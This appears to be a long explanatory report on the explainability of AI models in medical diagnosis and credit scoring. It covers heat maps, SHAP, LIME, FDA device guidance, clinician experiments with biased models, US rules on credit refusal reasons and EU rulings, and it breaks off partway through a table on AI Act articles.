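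Testing at a new hospital is an easier way to catch shortcuts, but it exposes only the ones that fail there. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites DeGrave and colleagues' warning that testing on outside data is not enough. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* gives a plausible example of why. Its heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence the output, highlighted the lungs but also breathing tubes and heart-monitor wires. Very sick patients have these in every hospital, so a network that relied on them could pass a test on three continents and still be useless for a patient who had just arrived with a cough.

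A randomized trial would probably reveal the weakness of such a network if it enrolled newly arrived patients and measured whether they got the right diagnosis sooner, because the network would do little to help them. But the trial would be slow and expensive, and the designers wouldn't learn from a disappointing result what to fix. If most of the patients enrolled were in intensive care, the network might even look good.

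Explanations can help people find the cause faster, but they can also mislead. A heat map that highlights both the lungs and a tube doesn't show which one determined the network's answer, and an expert may see in it whatever they expected. Editing the tube out of the image and running the network again shows more clearly whether the tube mattered, but as with any counterfactual, someone has to suspect the tube first.

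These methods work best when developers start with the least expensive. They can edit inputs and test on images from new hospitals before any patient is involved. Anna Goldenberg, a computer scientist at the SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, described a further step to Undark, in which a system runs on live hospital data without showing doctors its output, and its predictions are then compared with what happens. Trials can then be reserved for systems that pass these earlier tests. Of these methods, only a trial measures what happens to patients when doctors act on the output.

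### When American law asks for an explanation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the agency's current guidance on who qualifies. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out how FDA interprets the law's four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

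1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition gives companies a reason to make software understandable, but software that analyses images, including mammograms, fails the first condition regardless. Mirai, AsymMirai and Transpara would therefore all count as devices if a company sold them for medical use in the United States, and AsymMirai's red boxes would not exempt it.

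Opacity can determine whether FDA treats software that works from written records as a device. FDA gives the example of a program that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA would treat it as a device because doctors can't see which information it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

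A company can meet the condition without a readable model. FDA recommends that companies describe the inputs, the general method, the data and the results of validation in plain language, and it accepts machine learning as a method. Most of this information is closer to IBM's demand to know "what went into" a recommendation than to Rometty's "why". The company should also give doctors relevant information about the individual patient, and a list of influential variables would help. But the guidance sets no test of whether such a list accurately shows what influenced the model's output. A company could add feature attribution to an opaque model and argue that doctors can now review its advice. A misleading explanation could then replace a regulator's examination.

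The FDA limits this risk by excluding software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because doctors in a hurry have no time to review the software's advice and tend to rely on it too much. The readable pneumonia model might therefore qualify only if the FDA decided that the choice between treating a patient at home or in hospital was not urgent.

The exemption has recently widened. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte concludes in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that companies can sell more products without premarket FDA review.

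### What device review requires instead

Device review doesn't require an explanation of individual outputs. In May 2025, the FDA authorized Clairity's Allix5, which, like Mirai, predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram (FDA, 2025). Clairity had to test it on representative patients whose data wasn't used in development, report results separately for relevant groups of patients and types of machine, and show that the output stays stable when equipment or positioning changes. The company must also monitor performance after release, tell users the results, and provide a technical description of the algorithm.

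These conditions resemble the standardised tests that the Edinburgh researchers had proposed to the House of Lords committee. They would address several of the failures described here, including shortcuts that stop working on another machine. According to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA decisions, the company tested Allix5, a deep learning system, on 77,511 past examinations. Its AUC was 0.70, above the goal of 0.64. The tests did not show that it works for women with breast implants, the group in which a red box had revealed one of AsymMirai's errors.

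AsymMirai's five-year AUC of 0.66 was also above 0.64, though the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.63 and the patients were different. If a readable model can come this close to the required accuracy, a regulator could reasonably ask companies to report how such a model performs on the same data. The FDA did not make this a condition for Allix5.

The evidence for Allix5 came from old records, not from a trial like MASAI. It shows how well the software ranks women by risk, but not whether women live longer or avoid unnecessary tests when doctors use the ranking. FDA asks for less evidence for most devices than it asked of Clairity. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 AI devices on FDA's list as of September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology. Companies brought 1,553 of the 1,614 to market by showing that they were substantially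 equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually requires no new clinical trial. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

The true number of AI devices is probably higher. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries.

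According to Mesko, none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA is still working out how to test such products, which can produce free text on almost any subject instead of a score. In a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026, the FDA (2026) proposed benchmarks and clinical confirmation before release, then monitoring in proportion to the risk.

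## Hospital clinicians and a faulty model: do explanations help?

American law exempts some medical software from device review if doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption assumes that doctors who can see the basis will notice when it is bad. Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They showed hospital clinicians predictions from models with a gross fault, in some cases with pictures that pointed to the fault.

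### An age-biased model and its heat maps

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, they took an online survey in which they read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. They had no help with the first two cases, a model's predictions for the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last.

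Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and the rest from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. They randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw the prediction alone.

| Help the clinicians had | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Correct judgements |
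|---|---|---|
| None | | 73% |
| Sound model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | about 64% |

Heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the maps still made about 36 wrong judgements in every 100, compared with 27 when they worked alone. Most of the errors caused by the biased models were false positives, in which a clinician diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

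The heat maps themselves were not misleading. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights bones, not lungs. The researchers had trained the model behind it to predict age, which affects bone density, but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Jabbour said the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the predictions.

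A heat map shows which areas influenced a model, but the clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model is estimating age. That is hard for someone who doesn't know such faults exist. Nearly 67% of the participants were unaware models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, and the researchers suggested that a written description might work better than a picture.

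The study was an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently on a hospital ward, and the participants were younger than average. A clinician who used the same model every day might learn to distrust it after seeing a few 85-year-olds with clear lungs. But most real faults are subtler than this one, and doctors have no such experience with new software.

### Later experiments, including some in which explanations helped

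Hospitals don't deliberately make their models faulty, so it also matters whether explanations help when the advice is mostly right. Visual explanations seem to add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

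Written explanations did better in a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. Three of the four groups also received advice from the language model GPT-4. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

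Part of that gain may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect, though this also removed the cases where advice could make the most difference. The step-by-step format still did better in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

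Step-by-step explanations did not make it easier for radiologists to reject bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the answers with step-by-step explanations and 30.6% of those without them. When given a list of five suggestions, they followed the top one in 80% of such cases.

Doctors can also accept wrong answers that come with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. On their own, the 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly, and after seeing CORA's answers and sources they answered 82.6% correctly. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

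Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 76.9% of cases with apparent support and 34.0% without it. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 92.0% of cases without apparent support and 34.8% (8 of 23) with it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation generously because they already found the answer convincing.

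Average accuracy rose because CORA was right more often than the physicians were initially. In 219 decisions, only one of the two was right at first, and in 171 of those it was CORA. If the physicians had been as ready to be persuaded by a model as bad as the age-biased one, their accuracy would have fallen.

Explanations also increased agreement with AI advice in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). People followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also cites experiments by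 Xu and colleagues in which experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice about skin disease than lay people were, so expertise may offer some protection.

Other results are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall record of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, worked with eight professionals who mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. When they used an AI to check their finished work, a transparent version improved their marking of individual events by a median of about 30% over an opaque one, but it took more time.

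Eight people is a very small sample, and the transparent version also displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold, so the explanations may not account for all of the benefit. But the order of work is a plausible reason for the benefit, because people who have already committed to an answer can compare the model's advice with their own.

### How post-hoc methods work

The radiologists could check GPT-4's arguments against their medical knowledge, but they had no way to tell whether those arguments described the computation that had produced the diagnosis. Post-hoc methods try to link explanations to the computation by running the model on altered inputs or measuring how its output responds to changes in the input.

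LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates an opaque model near one case with a simpler model. It makes perhaps 1,000 altered versions of a patient's record and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the predictions, giving most influence to the versions closest to the real patient. If the weight for age were 0.002 per year, LIME would attribute 4 percentage points of predicted risk to age for a patient 20 years older than average. The feature weights depend on how widely LIME varies the record, and the linear approximation can be wrong where the opaque model's response is curved.

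SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, such as an average patient, and switches the features to the real patient's values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value, or share, is the change in output when the program switches that feature, averaged over every possible order. The shares always satisfy this equation:

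sum of the shares = output for this patient − output at the baseline

A model with 46 features, like the pneumonia network, has about 70 trillion combinations of switched and unswitched features, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of those combinations.

Two tiny models show what the shares can leave out. Each has two inputs, A and B, both off at the baseline.

| Inputs that are on | Output of "A and B" | Output of "A or B" |
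|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are on. In "A and B", switching A on adds 0 to the output if done before B and 1 if done after, so A's average share is 0.5. In "A or B", it adds 1 before B and 0 after, so A's share is again 0.5. B also gets 0.5 in both models. Yet turning A off changes the output of "A and B" from 1 to 0 and leaves the output of "A or B" at 1.

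If one hospital monitor sounded an alarm only for fever together with low oxygen, and another for either of them, SHAP would explain both alarms identically for a patient who had both, even though bringing down the fever would silence only the first. Any other method that treats the two inputs equally would also give each one half of the credit, because they play the same role in each monitor and their shares must add up to 1.

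Saliency maps are heat maps made from an image model's own calculations. The simplest kind measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel:

saliency of pixel *i* = ∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ

Here *S* is the model's score for a diagnosis, *x*ᵢ is the brightness of the pixel, and the expression is the slope, or gradient, of the score as that pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up these slopes along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image. GradCAM uses slopes in a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes as it works backwards through the layers, and often produces a sharper picture.

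Counterfactuals, or changes to the input that would reverse the output, do distinguish the two monitors, because treating the fever would stop one alarm, while stopping the other would also require raising the oxygen. For images, a program has to generate a realistic altered picture. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood, trusted and liked such pictures more than explanations from LIME and another attribution method. The experiments with clinicians suggest that trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for catching errors.

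### Saliency maps of randomized networks

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reveals almost nothing about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depended on the learned parameters should then have changed.

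Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomized parts of the network. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, produced almost the same picture no matter how much of the network they randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

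Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. The researchers point out that if an explanation stayed the same after diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans, it could not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

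This is partly because some explanation methods mostly reproduce the image. A simple edge detector, which traces outlines without learning anything, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. On a chest X-ray, such a map would follow the ribs and the borders of the heart, and a doctor could easily mistake it for evidence that the network had examined the right anatomy.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the randomization test depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both highlight it. The researchers instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained networks looked different from those for random ones. The original test therefore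 doesn't justify rejecting guided backpropagation in general, but it still shows that nobody can judge a map by how sensible it looks.

### Why a feature's share does not say what would happen if it changed

Explanation methods also routinely disagree about which features drive a given prediction, as *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* notes, citing Krishna and colleagues. One cause is that the methods measure different things. For "A or B" with both inputs on, SHAP gives A 0.5, while a method that removes A and records the change in output gives it 0. Both values are correctly calculated, but a user who sees only a bar chart labelled "importance" cannot tell which quantity it shows.

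Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the difficulty goes well beyond on-off inputs. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the share it would have on its own.

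Suppose a model whose only feature is temperature predicts a 10% risk of death at the baseline of 37°C and 30% for a patient at 40°C. Completeness requires temperature's share to be 20 percentage points. If the risk rises steadily with temperature, cooling the patient to 39.5°C lowers the prediction. But the risk could instead climb to 40% at 39°C and then fall to 30% at 40°C, so that the same cooling raises the prediction to about 35%. The share is the same in both cases because it depends only on the predictions at 37°C and 40°C.

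The theorem makes this general. Imagine a user who sees only the shares and has to say whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let *a* be the chance of correctly recognising a rising model and *b* the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each measured for the model on which the user does worst. Then:

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the shares are not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies when using them to tell whether the output depends on a feature at all near the patient's value. Changing a feature whose share is zero may still change the output.

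The proof assumes that the model could be any of a large family, including functions made of several straight pieces, which neural networks can represent. It also assumes a baseline some distance from the case in question. It does not apply if the user knows the model is a plain weighted sum, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP usually fails in practice.

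Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. Using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it, worked little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images no method was much better than chance. The researchers recommend changing the feature and running the model many times. Pomerleau did essentially this with the driving network ALVINN three decades earlier.

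One proposal is to credit groups of features as well as single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed there. The two monitors show why groups might help. For "A and B", all the credit goes to the pair. "A or B" can be written as A + B − (A × B), so each input gets a credit of 1 and the pair gets −1. However, the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the number of features.

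### Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanation

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's output from it. In September 2026, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tested LIME and SHAP this way. For each feature, the researchers averaged its shares of the predictions within each of 20 ranges of its value, then joined the averages into a curve. SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in opaque models' predictions.

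The score is 1 if the sum of the curves matches the model perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the model's average output. SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME scored 0.54. Much of LIME's shortfall came from its default settings, which shrink its weights, and its score rose to 0.76 when the researchers let a program rescale the curves. As a check, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. SHAP's score then fell to −0.42, worse than having no explanation, so the score does depend on what an explanation contains.

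The test also detects the kind of information missing from the two-monitor example. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common, the best pair of curves reproduces only two-thirds of the variation in "A and B", and the remaining third depends on the combination.

The researchers then tested other measures that people use to rate explanations by scoring an intact explanation and a version they had damaged with noise or shuffling. On faithfulness correlation, an established measure, the intact explanation scored higher 98% of the time. On two others, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate credit on a few features, the damaged version scored higher about two-thirds of the time, so a company could report excellent scores for an explanation that is wrong.

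An explanation can score well on the new test even if people can't understand it. For example, one that spread its information over 40 curves could get a high score but be useless to a doctor. The age-biased model's heat maps correctly highlighted the bones, but most clinicians' accuracy still suffered.

### Finding faults before a model reaches patients

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods cannot justify relying on a model's output for an individual patient, but that they can help developers troubleshoot and audit a model. Developers can make better use of an imperfect explanation than doctors, who have little time and only one patient's case to judge it by. Developers can compare thousands of cases, test a suspicion by editing the inputs, and drop it with little harm done if it proves wrong.

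*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that Deasy and colleagues trained to predict deaths in hospital from a large set of patient records, without first selecting the variables. On closer inspection, a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The association was real, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, but the predictions could go wrong if the hospital changed how it arranged religious visits. The researchers who found that COVID-19 networks relied on lettering at the edge of X-rays also used saliency maps.

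*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests a more systematic search. Developers make one list of the features that contribute most to correct predictions and another of those that contribute most to errors, then look for differences. It warns that the lists may overlap, in which case the comparison reveals little.

Developers of the age-biased pneumonia model would probably have become suspicious after seeing a few hundred heat maps with bright bones. They could also have found the fault without explanations by counting false positives in each age group. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues for relying on such verification instead of explanations, and cites the experiment with the 457 clinicians in support. Counting errors by group works only if somebody has thought of the right group and recorded it. Age is an obvious choice, but few people would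 think to group patients by whether a priest had visited.

Explanations are less useful for ruling out a fault in a model. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at finding features that affect a model when they shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

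## Credit scoring: laws that require reasons

Hospitals can choose whether to show doctors an explanation, but American lenders must give anyone they refuse credit the reasons or say how to get them. A lender that can't find out the reasons for its model's rejections breaks the law with every refusal, however accurate the model is. American consumer credit has therefore had a rule close to Ginni Rometty's since the 1970s, and the European Union is adding its own rules.

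### The American duty to give reasons

Congress created the duty to give reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, legislators wanted rejected applicants to learn specific reasons, such as that they had lived in the area for too short a time or had recently changed jobs. Lenders had often told applicants only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

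Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. Lenders have 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant their decision. They don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

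The lender must pick out the factors that counted against the applicant, but it does not have to explain how or why they did. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see its relevance. This duty falls between IBM's two demands, because it requires more than a list of everything that went into the decision but less than an account of how the model used the factors.

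### From a score to a refusal letter

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard that awards points for five factors and approves anyone with at least 200. An applicant gets 160 and is turned down. Under the official interpretation, the lender can choose the reasons it gives by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, it names the factors with the largest shortfalls.

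| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 60 | 62 | 2 | 90 | 30 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 25 | 45 | 20 | 53 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 33 | 18 | 35 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 32 | none | 34 | none |
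| Total | 160 | 202 | | 250 | |

If the lender gives two reasons, a comparison with people who just passed produces "card balances" and "recent applications", while a comparison with all applicants produces "past payments" and "card balances". Both letters would be accurate, but the applicant would try to fix different things depending on which one arrived. Even if the applicant raised the points for card balances and recent applications to the level of people who just passed, the total would be 198, still two points short.

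These reasons are at least faithful, because the lender did add up these points. SHAP, the feature attribution method, would give the same shortfalls for this scorecard with all applicants as its baseline.

A deep network does not assign separate points to each factor. An attribution method can still give each factor a share of the responsibility for a decision, but, as with the two hospital monitors, equal shares can hide that fixing only one problem would change nothing. The official interpretation allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it is hard to say what that means for a model without points to compare.

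### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the law does not permit lenders to use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence.

The circular did not prohibit any type of model, so a lender could use a deep network if it could identify the real reasons for each refusal. But the CFPB warned in a note that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders would have to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

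The note didn't specify how accurate an approximation had to be, and even one very accurate on average could give a particular applicant the wrong reasons. A lender could check a letter by changing the factors listed in it, running the model again and seeing whether the score rises. This would catch some false reasons, but it wouldn't reveal a principal reason that the letter had left out.

Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists 23 reasons for denying credit and leaves space for another, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023), the CFPB wrote that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the form if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected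 income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future income.

The same applied when a lender reduced an existing customer's credit limit because of where they shopped. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit based partly on purchases at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

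This standard is hard to meet with a network that processes thousands of individual purchases, because the network may combine them into learned features that have no ordinary name. A lender could describe such a feature broadly, which may be too vague, or cite one purchase that contributed to it, which may be misleading.

### The circulars' withdrawal

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau said it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It complained that many of its guidance documents were based on misreadings of the law, but identified no error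 in these two. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The 2023 circular stated that such circulars do not impose legal requirements. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, lists changes only to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not to those on refusal letters.

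The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, told the House Financial Services Committee in August 2026 that the circulars had stated the law correctly. A court could reach the same conclusion from the text of Regulation B, because a lender that doesn't know its reasons can't describe them accurately.

Enforcement has probably weakened more than the law has. The CFPB announced in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. A lender with an opaque model therefore has less to fear from the bureau than in 2023, but those authorities could still take action against it, and an applicant could still sue.

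### The readable model in the FICO challenge

The cost to lenders of having to give reasons depends on whether a readable model can predict defaults as well as an opaque one. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, held a competition on explaining credit models. It supplied anonymous records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their house. Entrants had to use 23 features to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

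FICO expected entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation, described by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. It sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and use of available credit. Each group produces its own risk score, and a weighted sum of the ten scores gives the overall risk:

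risk = σ(*b* + *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*r*₁₀)

Each *r* is one group's score, each *w* is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. A loan officer can see which group raised an applicant's risk and which features in that group were responsible, then give those features as the reasons in a refusal letter.

The team reported that this model was as accurate as neural networks on the same data. Many kinds of models, both readable and opaque, classify roughly 70% to 75% of these borrowers correctly. About 52% of the borrowers fell behind, so predicting that outcome for everyone would be right about 52% of the time. Researchers from IBM won the competition with a short set of rules, which was also readable. FICO gave Rudin's team a separate award.

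This agrees with the evidence from pneumonia and reoffending that readable models do well on tables of meaningful features. But one of the 23 features is itself a risk estimate that summarizes other information about the borrower. The Duke model shows how much that estimate counted, but not which information produced it. A lender could hardly give "external risk estimate" as a reason in a refusal letter, since that is close to telling applicants that their score was too low. The lender would need to get the underlying reasons from whoever produced the estimate.

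The competition also did not test models on the kinds of data that give lenders the most reason to want deep networks, such as long streams of individual transactions. Readable models may lose more accuracy on such data.

### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

In Europe, a right to an explanation comes from data protection law. When a computer makes a decision without human involvement that significantly affects someone, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask the organisation responsible for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, but the EU's highest court interpreted it in a case that began with a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

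An Austrian phone company refused to give a customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.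 The agency disclosed nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied. CK then took the city to court.

That court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert said the agency should give CK the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

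The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A full description of every step would not be enough either, according to the headnotes published by Data Protection Hub. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

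The expert wanted CK to have enough material to recalculate her score, while the Court wanted an account that an ordinary person could follow. Such an account helps CK decide whether to object, but she can't confirm that it is true without the formula or other people's scores.

The Court partly solved this problem by requiring an agency that considers some of the information a trade secret, or other people's protected data, to give it to the data protection authority or a court rather than directly to the customer. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant who challenged the secrecy of COMPAS, had no comparable procedure.

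The owner of an opaque network could meet some of this judgment's requirements more easily than others. The owner can truthfully report that, for example, an extra €300 of monthly income would have led to approval, but this counterfactual would not reveal whether the applicant's postcode had mattered more than income. Explaining how the network used each piece of data is much harder. The words "actually applied" appear to rule out an explanation that sounds reasonable but does not match the network's computation.

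### The AI Act as a condition of sale

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the product as well as the decision. A company must meet the Act's requirements before it sells a high-risk system in the EU or starts using one it built itself. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not detecting financial fraud. Developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

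Three of the Act's articles bear most directly on opacity:

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and risks |
| 14 | Developer, with duties for users elsewhere in the Act | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it |
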